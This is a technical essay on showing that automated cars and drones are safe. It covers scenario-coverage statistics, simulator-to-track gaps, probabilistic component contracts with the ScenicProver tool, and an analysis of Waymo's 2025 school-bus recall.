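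Waymo's 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes suggests that fixes generalise to some extent, or that the tail is not heavy enough to prevent large improvements. Koopman replies that retraining does not always fix a fault, and cites Waymo's trouble with school buses. He also notes that robotaxi companies rely on remote assistants, who help when the car is unsure. This works only if the car recognises that it needs help and the assistant understands the scene, has enough time and control to resolve the problem, and makes no mistake. Waymo's record is therefore evidence of how well cars and assistants perform together, and weaker evidence of how well the software alone handles rare events.

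Nobody can list every driving scenario, so this premise is also false as stated. A safety argument needs an estimate of the risk from unlisted scenarios, based on data from real traffic.

### Tests and traffic in different proportions

Suppose a tester runs 100 tests in each of ten categories and the car fails once. The pass rate is 99.9 per cent regardless of how common each category is in traffic, but the estimated failure rate in traffic depends on how common the category with the failure is. If that category makes up half of all real encounters, the estimate is 0.5 × 1/100, or one in 200. If it makes up one encounter in 100,000, the estimate is one in 10 million.

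The number of faults that developers fix is an equally poor guide. Zhao and colleagues cite E. Adams's study of large IBM software systems, which found that more than 60 per cent of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Developers could fix hundreds of such faults and hardly change how often the system fails.

Zhao and colleagues use a simple model to compare scenario tests with tests drawn at their natural frequency, as in ordinary driving. The car has a single fault, which developers remove completely once a test reveals it. If the fault causes a failure in a share q of real encounters, the expected failure rate after t naturally drawn tests is

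q × (1 − q)ᵗ.

If testers instead run tᵢ tests in each category i, and each of these reveals the fault with probability dᵢ, the expected failure rate is

q × Π (1 − dᵢ)^tᵢ,

where Π means that the factors for all categories are multiplied together. Take 10,000 tests, 100 categories and a fault that appears in 1 per cent of the scenarios in one category.

| Share of real encounters in the affected category | Chance that natural sampling finds the fault | Chance that 100 tests per category find it |
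|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 5 | Almost 100% | 63% |

Running the same number of tests in each category is much better at finding the fault in the rare category but worse at finding the fault in the common one. The fault in the common category is also far more dangerous if it remains. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither method is better in general.

Test scenarios don't have to occur as often as they do in real traffic if testers know the real frequencies, because testers can then correct for the difference by weighting the results, as in importance sampling. The 2018 paper on rare-event simulation proposed this kind of solution. It aimed to estimate how often a measure of safety falls below a threshold in standard traffic, rather than to prove the car correct.

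The real frequencies are harder to determine than to use, partly because, as Zhao and colleagues note, they change over time, for example with new roads and roadworks. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) add in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* that unusual events often occur together, such as floods or costumes at Halloween. If a costume makes the network miss pedestrians, a whole fleet may fail this way on the same evening, before anyone can correct the fault, and an accurate yearly average would not reveal that risk.

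### Failures between the tested points

Suppose that only the gap varies in the earlier cut-in scenario, from 5 to 50 metres, and that the planner brakes when the gap is below 17 metres and changes lane when it is above 17.5. At gaps in between, it keeps switching between these plans and hits the car that cut in. A tester who tries gaps of 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 metres runs ten tests. Every 5-metre interval contains a test, so coverage is 100 per cent, and the car passes all ten. But if real gaps are spread evenly over the range, it collides in 0.5/45, or 1.1 per cent, of these cut-ins.

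To be sure of hitting a failure region half a metre wide, the tester has to place tests at most half a metre apart, which takes 91 tests. Covering all six quantities in the scenario at the same resolution takes 91⁶ tests, or about 570 billion. At one second per simulation, they would take about 18,000 years.

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, observed this kind of indecision in a real car, whose planner alternated between yielding to a pedestrian and passing in front of him. They had first simulated the situation 1,294 times, varying three parameters. The car came too close to the pedestrian in about 2 per cent of the simulations, and they found no relation between the parameters and collisions simple enough for a few hand-picked tests to reveal.

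Physics sometimes lets us infer the results of similar tests from a single test. In the earlier example with an initial gap of 15 metres, the two cars came no closer than 7.5 metres. If both cars brake at the same moments, reducing the initial gap by 1 metre also reduces the smallest distance by 1 metre. The car would therefore avoid a collision at every initial gap above 7.5 metres. But this conclusion no longer holds if the planner chooses a different manoeuvre at some of those gaps.

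A better solution is to draw the values at random. About 270 random gaps have a 95 per cent chance of including one from the failure region. This number does not depend on the region's shape or on how many quantities vary, provided that the region still contains 1.1 per cent of the cases. But serious failures are usually much rarer. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* uses the example of one car following another to show how almost all random tests can fall on safe cases. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of Rarity" for Autonomous Vehicles*, regard this rarity, combined with the large number of quantities that describe traffic, as the root cause of the safety problem. Testers can search for the failure region and then weight what they find, but the search may still miss a region.

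### The simulator and the road

Fremont and colleagues also tested how well their simulations predicted what happens on a track. They built a digital copy of part of a test site in California. In the simulated scenario, a car running Baidu's Apollo software turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian starts, how far he walks before hesitating and how long he hesitates. They counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

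They selected seven cases from the 1,294 simulations and repeated them in 23 runs on the real site, using a Lincoln saloon and a pedestrian dummy on a moving platform.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe by a small margin | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe in 62.5 per cent of their track runs, and cases that were safe in simulation were safe in 93.3 per cent of theirs. The simulator was therefore very useful for choosing tests, since only about 2 per cent of simulated cases were unsafe. It was much less useful for showing that the car is safe, because one unsafe run in the 15 track runs of safe cases is compatible with a true rate of unsafe runs of up to about 28 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence and even if the runs were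 independent.

The distances also differed. In one case the car stayed at least 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 metres in a track run. In another, the minimum distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres across five track runs. Possible causes included errors in satellite positioning, a dummy that someone had to start by hand, and simulated laser data with too few points. Fremont and colleagues concluded that the simulation was not accurate enough to derive guarantees about the real car.

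They used a version of Apollo from January 2019, so the percentages are weak evidence about current simulators. But practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat*, the 2026 study of testing at several companies, still describe a gap between simulation and reality. Lighting, shadows and reflections are costly or difficult to reproduce, and newer rendering techniques reduce the differences without removing them. A simulator may be good enough for testing the planner but not perception. The network in the car may also behave differently from the one in the simulator, because engineers convert and compress it to run on the car's computer.

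Zhao and colleagues propose measuring a simulator's accuracy by checking whether simulated and real tests give nearly the same estimate of the failure rate. In their invented example, the car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road, or 3.4 per cent, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25 per cent. The developers want 95 per cent confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points. The data give them only 83 per cent confidence, so they have to run more simulations or improve the simulator.

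Comparing failure rates in the simulator and on the road is feasible for near misses but not for rare crashes. If the car crashes in one scenario out of a million, 500 scenarios on the road will almost certainly contain no crash, and a simulator in which the car can never crash would match that result. Equal failure rates can also come from entirely different failures, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. To trust the simulator with rare crashes, developers also need evidence that its models of sensors, tyres and brakes are correct.

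### Changes after the tests

Like road mileage, test results strictly apply only to the version of the car that produced them. In the same mailing-list discussion as Jones's post, Koopman notes that changes in the car's surroundings can also invalidate earlier experience. Other road users may change their behavior too. For example, pedestrians who learn that driverless cars always stop may begin to step out in front of them.

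Developers also change the car in response to the tests. Suppose it fails 10 of 100 scenarios sampled in proportion to how often they occur in traffic, and developers fix each failure with a change that works only in that exact scenario. The car then passes all 100 but still fails in about 10 per cent of encounters in traffic. Koopman, Kane and Black call this the pesticide paradox, a software-testing term for the fact that debugging a program until it passes a set of tests removes only the faults those tests can find.

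The remedy is to keep some scenarios secret from the car's developers and to replace them once they have been used to correct the car. About 300 new scenarios without a failure are enough, by the zero-failure formula, to show with 95 per cent confidence that the car fails in fewer than 1 per cent of such encounters. Assessors under the UN rules can choose their own tests for the same purpose.

After a software update, scenario tests have an advantage over road mileage. Developers can repeat a million simulations within days, but they cannot repeat 275 million miles of driving. They can also search for effects of the update, for example with a method in the review by Song and colleagues that looks for scenarios in which the old and the new software behave differently. Changes in traffic are harder to deal with, because developers first have to notice them on the road.

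### How practitioners decide that coverage is enough

Since all six premises are doubtful in some respect, someone has to judge when the evidence is good enough. *In the Driver's Seat* (July 2026) examines how companies make that judgment. The researchers interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in Sweden, China, Germany, Britain, Japan and Belgium, for 45 to 75 minutes each. Seven were people the researchers already knew or had met through earlier work with industry. The researchers marked relevant passages in the transcripts without fixing categories in advance, then grouped the passages into themes.

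The practitioners described several grounds for moving to the next stage of testing:

- results that meet requirements set before the tests,
- measures of performance and coverage,
- mileage targets for each stage of a release, and
- engineering experience, where the limits are unclear.

Time and money also affected how much they tested. None of the nine described an established method for deciding when scenarios are realistic enough or cover enough.

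Nine interviews cannot show that no such method exists. None of the interviewees was based in the United States, where Waymo and Tesla operate, and a company might keep a good method secret. But most of the nine worked for very large manufacturers, and five had at least seven years of experience with automated driving. If a widely accepted method existed, at least one of them would probably have mentioned it.

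Song and colleagues looked for an answer in the research literature in a review published in May 2026. Four practitioners at one car company proposed 12 questions about testing for the review, and five rated their importance. Two questions shared the highest score, 4.4 out of 5. One was how a car's software architecture affects the way it should be tested. The other was how to argue that testing is complete when the car uses an end-to-end network.

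A search produced 1,389 papers, of which Song and colleagues judged 17 relevant to the two questions. Sixteen of these present methods for generating critical scenarios. Only one deals with completeness, by selecting scenarios from recordings and varying them realistically, but its method does not ensure that testing is complete. Song and colleagues list four open questions: what coverage to aim for, how much is achievable, how to measure it, and how the measure relates to safety.

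The review was meant to be quick rather than exhaustive. It included only papers that explicitly concern end-to-end systems, so it leaves out general work on coverage, such as the stopping rule of Hauer and colleagues. Still, a ratio of sixteen to one suggests that researchers on end-to-end driving have put far more effort into finding failures than into deciding when to stop looking.

### The claim that scenario tests support

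Defenders of scenario testing can fairly object that few experts believe coverage alone proves safety. De Gelder and colleagues, who developed the coverage measures for the highD recordings, leave the question of whether the data and scenarios are complete to future research. They present scenarios as a source of tests within an assessment that also includes driving on real roads. The UN rules likewise add audits and monitoring after launch.

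Within such an assessment, scenario tests are valuable for finding faults. Fremont and colleagues needed eight people for half a day to set up their track tests, and another half-day for about 25 runs. In simulation, they could try over a thousand cases without endangering anyone, and these led them to a fault that caused a real collision with the dummy on the track. Testers can also concentrate on dangers that a fleet would meet only once in millions of miles.

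A conclusion from a failed test also depends on far fewer premises than one from a passed test. If the simulator is accurate for that case, one realistic collision shows that the car has a fault, even if the list of categories is incomplete. A passed test supports a conclusion about safety only if the other premises also hold.

A large set of passed tests can support a limited claim about probability, namely that this version of the car fails in less than a certain share of encounters in the listed categories, under the stated distribution of conditions. The claim holds only as far as the simulator is accurate. Running enough tests is not the main obstacle. Suppose a car meets one cut-in every 10 miles, and a regulator accepts one collision from cut-ins per 10 million miles. The car may then fail in at most one in a million cut-ins. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, a tester needs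 about 3 million random simulations without a collision, which 100 computers can finish in a little over eight hours at one second per simulation.

More simulations of this kind would not reveal dangers missing from the list, coat colours that the simulator never shows, or changes in how people drive. Developers need data from real roads to bound these risks, and for fatal crashes they again need data from hundreds of millions of miles.

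## Combining component contracts with scenario tests

Proofs can reduce the range of conditions that scenario tests need to cover. If engineers prove that a car keeps its distance in clear air behind a wide vehicle, testers can focus their simulations on rain and motorcycles. But a proof covers every run that satisfies its assumption, while tests show only that failures are rare. To combine the two in one claim about the car, engineers need contracts that hold with a stated probability.

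### Probability and confidence

Vin and colleagues define this probability over simulator runs, each of which plays out a randomly drawn scene. The contract holds in a run if the component meets its guarantee or the assumption fails. The contract's probability p is the chance that it holds in a random run.

Nobody knows p exactly, so testers calculate a lower bound from a limited number of runs. The confidence c is the minimum share of these bounds that would be correct if testers repeated the whole series of tests many times.

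If all n runs pass, Kalra and Paddock's zero-failure formula gives the lower bound

p = (1 − c)^(1/n).

After 1,000 passes, the bound is 99.3 per cent at 99.9 per cent confidence, or 99.7 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, so a bound means little without its confidence level. To show at 99.9 per cent confidence that a component fails at most once in a million runs, testers need about 6.9 million passes, compared with about 3 million at 95 per cent.

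A poor component can also satisfy its contract with high probability, because every run in which the assumption fails counts as satisfying the contract. Suppose a laser sensor's contract assumes clear air, the air is clear in 10 per cent of runs, and the sensor breaks its guarantee in half of those. The sensor still satisfies its contract in 95 per cent of runs. Engineers therefore also need to know how often the assumption holds.

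### Where theories put the probability

Several papers add probabilities to contracts. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) defines the probability that a component satisfies a contract and the probability that one contract refines another. The paper calls this theory very general, with few direct applications. *Probabilistic Contracts* uses contracts for reliability and availability, and reduces checking them to standard verification problems. *Probabilistic contracts for component-based design* describes components as Interactive Markov Chains, which are diagrams of states connected by random transitions and actions.

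*Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (Li, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2017) instead puts the probability inside the assumption and guarantee, so a system either meets the contract or does not. For example, a guarantee might require that, at any time of day, a room has a more than 80 per cent probability of being comfortable.

"At every moment, the distance is safe with a probability of 99 per cent" is a much weaker guarantee than "with a probability of 99 per cent, the distance is safe throughout the run". If a run has 20 moments and failures at different moments are independent, as few as 82 per cent of runs may be safe throughout under the weaker guarantee. Li, Nuzzo and colleagues' contracts give the weaker guarantee but are easier to compute with. For linear systems with random disturbances, software can check the contracts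 and derive a controller by solving optimisation problems. One of the examples is an aircraft's electrical power system.

In *A Theory of Probabilistic Contracts* (2024), Hampus and Nyberg assign probabilities to complete histories of a system's behaviour. Their theory allows time and physical quantities to vary continuously, and covers randomness from sources such as human behaviour and sensors that report nonexistent objects. Engineers use rules of inference to prove that the contracts of the parts imply the contract of the whole. Hampus and Nyberg demonstrate this on emergency braking. They note that many safety specifications limit the probability of an unwanted event within a time interval. In one of their examples, the probability that a system reaches an unsafe state within 10,000 hours must be below 0.05.

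*Towards Probabilistic Contracts for Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blohm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2025) also concerns probabilistic contracts. According to Vin and colleagues, this work and that of Hampus and Nyberg extend contract theory in much the same way as their own, but concentrate on the abstract theory. Vin and colleagues' tool, ScenicProver, obtains the probabilities from tests, proofs and stated assumptions.

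### Combining the probabilities of the parts

Suppose one part breaks its contract in at most a share 1 − p₁ of runs and another in at most 1 − p₂. The share of runs in which at least one of them fails cannot be larger than the sum of the two. Both contracts therefore hold with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − p₁) − (1 − p₂) = p₁ + p₂ − 1.

This is the *union bound*. Three parts at 99 per cent each give 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 − 2, or 97 per cent.

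The bound holds regardless of how the failures are related. If they were independent, the result would be 0.99³, or 97.03 per cent, so for a few reliable parts the bound is only slightly lower than the figure under independence. If fog made all three parts fail in the same runs, the true figure would be 99 per cent. The bound becomes useless with many parts. For 100 parts at 99 per cent it is zero, while independence would give 37 per cent.

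Splitting a system into parts can also increase the amount of testing. If a car is allowed to fail in one run in a million and has three parts, an equal split allows each part to fail in one run in three million. Each part then needs about 21 million passes, while testing the whole car takes 6.9 million. Splitting the car reduces testing only if engineers have proofs or other easily obtained evidence for some of the parts.

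Vin and colleagues multiply the confidences, so two results at 99.9 per cent confidence give a combined result at 99.8 per cent. This assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, but the assumption makes almost no difference here, because the union bound gives 99.8 per cent without it. A mistake shared by both tests, such as a fault in the simulator they both use, is more serious. It can make both results wrong at any level of confidence, because the confidence accounts only for random sampling error.

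All the probabilities must also refer to the same distribution of runs. If engineers measured the brakes on a dry track and the camera in mixed weather, they cannot directly combine the two figures. The distribution also depends on how the car drives, so a new controller can change the camera's error rate. After changing some components, engineers must therefore retest the others too, unless they have proved the others' contracts for every run.

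### How ScenicProver works

Vin and colleagues first published ScenicProver in November 2025. To use it, an engineer goes through five steps:

1. *Environment.* The engineer writes a Scenic program for the road, weather and traffic, from which the software draws scenes.
2. *Components.* The engineer declares the inputs and outputs of each part. A part can be readable code or a black box.
3. *Contracts.* The engineer writes assumptions and guarantees in temporal logic. For example, whenever the measured distance is no greater than the danger threshold plus the sensor error, the command must be full braking.
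4. *Evidence.* The engineer supports each contract with simulations, a proof in the theorem prover Lean 4, or an assumption with a stated probability and confidence.
5. *Combination.* The software combines the contracts, partly with the Pacti tool, and calculates the probability for the whole system. It prints the argument as a tree that leads down to the individual tests, proofs and assumptions.

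Lean can check only components written in a simple part of the language, without loops, so a neural network has to be tested. The engineer also has to prove some steps between contracts. In the braking study, the last step involves non-linear arithmetic with rounding, for which no algorithm can decide every case.

Vin and colleagues wrote the proofs for the braking study by hand, which took significant time. For the drone study, the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote them in a few minutes. ScenicProver uses the contracts to generate the statements to be proved, and Lean checks the proofs, so a faulty proof from the AI would fail. Lean does not detect a contract that omits something important.

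#### Saving tests where a proof applies

Vin and colleagues add a new operation to the contract algebra, the *weak merge*:

C₁ ⋈ C₂ = (A₁ ∪ A₂, G₁ ∪ G₂ ∪ ¬(A₁ ∪ A₂)).

Ordinary merging requires both assumptions to hold at once, but here one is enough. Let a be the share of runs in which A₁ holds, p₁ the probability that C₁ holds in those runs, and p₂ the probability that C₂ holds in the others. The merged contract then has a probability of at least

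a × p₁ + (1 − a) × p₂.

If engineers have proved C₁, then p₁ is 1. ScenicProver draws a scene and checks whether A₁ holds in it. If A₁ holds, it counts the scene as a pass without simulating it; otherwise it runs the simulation. This saves time only if ScenicProver can tell from the start of the scene whether A₁ holds. It can do so if A₁ is about weather that stays the same throughout the run, but not if A₁ requires a clear view, because a lorry may block the view later.

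The merged contract also has a weaker guarantee. If a camera is accurate to 2 metres by day and 5 metres by night, the weak merge guarantees only 5-metre accuracy at any time. In both of Vin and colleagues' studies, the two contracts had the same guarantee, so merging did not weaken it.

### Emergency braking and a drone

In the braking study, the laser sensor guarantees an error of at most 0.1 metres in clear weather, and the radar guarantees the same if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide. Vin and colleagues proved in Lean that when both are this accurate, the median of the three sensor readings is too, whatever the camera reports. The weather was clear and the car ahead was wide enough in 35 per cent of scenes, so they simulated only the rest.

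They also proved that the controller brakes when it should. They assumed that full braking slows the car by the specified amount with at least 99 per cent probability, at 99.9 per cent confidence. After eight hours of simulation, the bound for perception was 95.59 per cent. The union bound subtracts one percentage point for the brakes, which leaves 94.59 per cent for the whole car. The figure assumed for the brakes limits the result to 99 per cent, however well perception works.

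In the drone study, a simulated drone flies along a wall in the wind. It must stay more than 1 metre from the wall and the floor, and must keep approaching each one while it is far from it. It has two position sensors, one that uses satellites and one that uses a camera and motion sensors. Vin and colleagues assumed that the first is accurate to 0.3 metres when satellite reception is good, and that the second is equally accurate in light wind. They also assumed the drone follows its commands closely in moderate wind. From these assumptions and their proofs about the software, they derived the result for the 53 per cent of scenes in which all the conditions held.

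| | Braking, all scenes simulated | Braking, with proof | Drone, all scenes simulated | Drone, with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid runs counted | 3,594 | 5,519 | 1,752 | 3,718 |
| Runs simulated | 3,594 | 3,643 | 1,752 | 1,738 |
| Contract violations | 220 | 197 | 0 | 0 |
| Bound for the system | 91.55% | 94.59% | 99.61% | 99.81% |
| Confidence | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

For the drone, both series of tests took eight hours and found no violation. The proof let the software count 1,980 scenes without simulating them, which roughly halved the upper bound on the failure rate, from 0.39 to 0.19 per cent. In general, if a proof covers a share *a* of the scenes, testers need only 1 − *a* times as many simulations for the same bound. A proof for 90 per cent of scenes would reduce the number of simulations by a factor of ten.

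The bound depends just as much on the drone's assumed guarantees, which Vin and colleagues gave a probability of 100 per cent. If the two sensors and the flight control each met their guarantees in only 99.9 per cent of the scenes under rated conditions, the bound would fall to about 99.65 per cent, losing nearly all of its improvement over plain simulation.

### A discrepancy in the braking results

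Vin and colleagues report that, for braking, their method gives a better bound in 15 minutes than the baseline does in eight hours. The baseline also splits the car into parts, although they describe it as testing the system as a whole. It uses the same proof for the controller and the same assumption about the brakes, and differs only in replacing the proof about the sensors with more simulations.

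The two braking results are also inconsistent. Both analyses estimate the probability that perception satisfies the same contract over the same program of scenes. In the analysis with the proof, perception breaks the contract in at most 4.41 per cent of runs. At that rate, the baseline's 3,594 runs would include at most about 158 violations on average, but the baseline recorded 220. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, because such a count typically varies by only about 12.

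One possible explanation is that the simulated radar and laser sometimes break the guarantees that the proof relies on, which would make the higher bound wrong even inside the simulator. Another is that the two series differed in some setting. Either way, the saved simulations explain little of the gain from 91.55 to 94.59 per cent. If the baseline had found the same overall failure rate as the analysis with the proof (3.6 per cent), its bound would have been about 94.4 per cent, 0.2 percentage points lower.

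A developer could investigate this by simulating only 300 of the scenes that the proof covers. The counts suggest a failure rate of about 7 per cent in these scenes, which would produce about 20 violations. ScenicProver's weak merge skips the runs that would expose a false assumption, so it makes sense to still run a small sample of them.

### What the bounds mean on a road

In the braking study, all three sensors were short programs that took the true distance from the simulator and added an error, so no neural network processed a camera image. The radar's chance of a large error rose as the car ahead became narrower, while the camera's error was always small and random. The drone's sensors worked in a similar way. Vin and colleagues say they simplified both studies to illustrate the method, and they plan a larger study of a real system. The results show that software can combine different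 kinds of evidence, but they are not evidence that a learned component can meet a useful contract.

The braking contract also applies only when the automated car starts from standstill at a safe distance, both cars stay below a fixed speed, and the car ahead never slows faster than the automated car can. Like the following distance in RSS, it does not cover a driver who brakes harder than assumed.

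The share of scenes that the proof covers depends on the Scenic program. If clear weather and a wide car ahead occurred together in 10 per cent of scenes instead of 35, the same test results would give a bound of about 93 per cent. To use the figure for a particular city, a developer therefore has to know how often it rains there and how many vehicles are narrow.

Even with the right frequencies, the bound would apply only to the simulator. Vin and colleagues say so in a footnote and leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. The track tests by Fremont and colleagues show that this gap can affect whether a car is judged safe.

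The bounds are also far weaker than road traffic requires. Under the braking result, the car could come within 5 metres of the one ahead in up to about one run in 18, and under the drone result, a violation could occur in up to about one run in 500. If a car had to brake for another once a mile and every violation injured someone, it could fail in at most one run in 265,000 to match the human drivers' rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles reported by El Español.

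Coming within 5 metres is usually not a crash, and 94.59 per cent is a lower bound, so the simulated car may be much safer than this comparison suggests. The perception contract in particular is stricter than safety requires. A single error of 0.2 metres during a run breaks it, though the car would probably still stop in time.

But a developer can show a regulator only a lower bound. To show a failure rate of at most one in 265,000 runs at 99.9 per cent confidence, a tester needs about 1.8 million passes. At the speed of the drone simulations, this would take one computer nearly a year and 100 computers a few days. To match the human death rate under the same assumptions, the tester would need more than 600 million passes. Proofs can reduce these numbers, but only by the share of scenes they cover.

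### Checking whether a model fits a new environment

All these bounds depend on a model of how often perception errs, and the model may be wrong where the car is used. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, propose a way to measure this. They verify a system in one environment and then use data from another to estimate whether the model still fits:

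1. *Abstraction.* They divide the system's possible states into tiles and record how often perception produces each estimate in each tile. They replace every frequency with an interval, which is wider where they have less data.
2. *Verification.* A program called a model checker searches the intervals for the frequencies that are worst for safety. It calculates the probability of a safe run in that case, 1 − β.
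3. *Validation.* They collect estimates in the new environment. For each tile, they calculate the probability that the new frequencies lie inside the old intervals, and combine these results into a single figure, 1 − γ.

The third step is Bayesian. It starts with a prior that treats all possible frequencies as equally likely and updates it with the new counts. It then draws many sets of frequencies from the updated distribution and counts how many fall inside the intervals. The result is a guarantee that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system is safe in the new environment with a probability of at least 1 − β.

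Peper and colleagues first tried this on a simulated agent that must cross a square area and reach a target without hitting a barrier behind it. The agent can only estimate the target's position. The researchers divided the area into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. For an agent starting in the corner farthest from the target, the model checker gave a success probability of at least 69 per cent.

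They then collected new data from four environments without any change and ten in which the estimates were off by a constant amount.

| | Unchanged (4) | Shifted (10) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of successful runs | 100% | 2.5–50.5% |
| Confidence that the model fits | 0.65–0.78 | 0.0000 |

The separation is perfect, but the cases were easy because the agent failed in about half or more of its runs in every shifted environment. Its developers would notice that many failures without any statistics. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts, for which developers most need such a check, because they could not say conclusively whether the model still applied to those shifts.

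The way Peper and colleagues combine the tiles is a bigger problem. Their theorem requires the new frequencies to lie inside the intervals in all tiles, but the figures in the table are medians over the tiles, so a median of 0.78 does not give 78 per cent confidence in the safety guarantee. The median could stay high even if perception became unreliable in a third of the tiles, for example those near the barrier. They chose the median because tiles with few data produced very low values, which made the minimum a poor indicator. That is a sensible choice for an alarm.

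Wider intervals are more likely to include the frequencies of a new environment, but they also include worse frequencies, which lowers the guaranteed probability of success. Tile size also has a large effect. When Peper and colleagues reduced the side of a tile from 1 unit to 0.75, the guaranteed probability rose from 3.6 to 69.5 per cent, while the confidence that the model fits fell from 0.46 to 0.31.

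In their second test, a network did process images. It used pictures with added noise to estimate the position of a simulated car that has to gain momentum to climb a hill. For some starting states close to the goal and at high speed, the car had a guaranteed 99.91 per cent probability of reaching the top.

Both systems have only two state variables, and Peper and colleagues name scale as the most obvious limitation. The 576 tiles come from dividing each of the two variables into 24 parts. With six variables, as in the cut-in scenario, the same division would produce 24⁶ tiles, or about 190 million, and each tile would need its own data.

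A developer could apply the same kind of check to the sensor models in ScenicProver without dividing up the whole state space. The radar model, for instance, specifies how often large errors occur for cars of different widths. The developer could check these frequencies against recordings from the road, using distances from a more accurate instrument as the reference. If the frequencies differed only for motorcycles, the developer would have to correct the model and repeat the simulations with narrow vehicles. The proof for wide cars in clear weather would still apply, as long as the recordings also showed that the radar and laser met their guarantees under those conditions.

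## The Waymo school-bus recall

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop sign while children get on or off, and other drivers have to wait. In 2025 Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. The case is hard for both methods. Any tester would list a stopped school bus as a scenario category, so an incomplete list does not explain the failure. Waymo's explanation also involves two individually sensible rules.

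### From the first violations to the recall

Atlanta's school district reported six cases between May and 11 November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* The best documented case happened on 22 September. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a car with no safety driver came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus and halted. It then steered around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and drove past the extended stop arm on the left.

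NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October. The agency listed only this one case but thought there had probably been others, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. The Austin school district then reported 19 cases since the start of the school year. In one of them, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

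Waymo gave its explanation in the filing for recall 25E084, which the agency published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The failure had three steps:

1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for a bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm.
2. Software that keeps the car from obstructing priority vehicles, a group that includes public buses and school buses, determined that the car might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle.
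3. The software concluded that the car should get out of the way, and the car drove on while the bus was still signalling.

The cars already had this software before the failures began, but according to Waymo the behaviour appeared only with the release of 20 August, which changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions and reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. Between 5 and 17 November the company installed a correction on all affected cars, so that getting out of the way no longer took priority over waiting for a signalling bus. It filed the recall on 10 December. Waymo attributed 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November to the fault and reported no collisions.

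The district's count implies that the first Atlanta cases date from May. If so, this explanation cannot cover them, because they happened before the August release.

The official documents also give different numbers of vehicles. The recall filing covers 3,067 driving systems, while NHTSA's later inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo may have retired some cars in between, but later retirements do not explain the difference if RTTNews (2026) is right that Waymo had updated 2,895 cars by 17 November 2025. The difference is under 6 per cent and does not affect any of the arguments about the cause.

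### Violations after the update

Waymo's cars received their 20th citation in Austin on 1 December, two weeks after the company had finished the update, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) put the count at 23 in Austin and nine in Atlanta by late January 2026. On 23 January, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own investigation. The NTSB investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them.

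NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a different failure, on 12 January. An empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction on an undivided road and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during that stop. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

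On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first inquiry and opened a recall query, which examines whether a repair was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total is confidential. In the public figures, the two districts had reported 25 cases by 20 November 2025 and only seven more by late January. NHTSA must therefore know of many later cases that the districts had not reported by then, or have left out many of the earlier ones.

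Most incidents came after the update, so it did not end them, but it may still have reduced their frequency. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks. If NHTSA's count runs to November 2026, it covers roughly 35 school weeks after the update. At an unchanged weekly rate, about 80 per cent of the incidents would have occurred in that later period. If only just over half did, the weekly rate fell by about three-quarters. The fleet was also driving more, so the rate per mile would have fallen further.

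### Waymo's replies

Waymo told Reuters that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. In autumn 2025, its cars were committing about 1.5 violations a week in Austin alone. At that rate, they would have committed about 30 violations in the roughly 20 school weeks between March and early November. If the district was still recording and citing violations as before, chance can't explain the lack of citations. But a citation depends on a camera and someone following up on the recording, so the lack of citations doesn't prove there were no violations.

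Waymo has also pointed to its wider safety record, claiming 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers and 92 per cent fewer with injured pedestrians. NPR notes that two independent analyses support the claim that its cars are safer. These figures count only crashes, so they exclude cases where a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone. By the zero-failure formula, 23 passes in Austin without a collision are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a collision risk of up to 12 per cent per pass.

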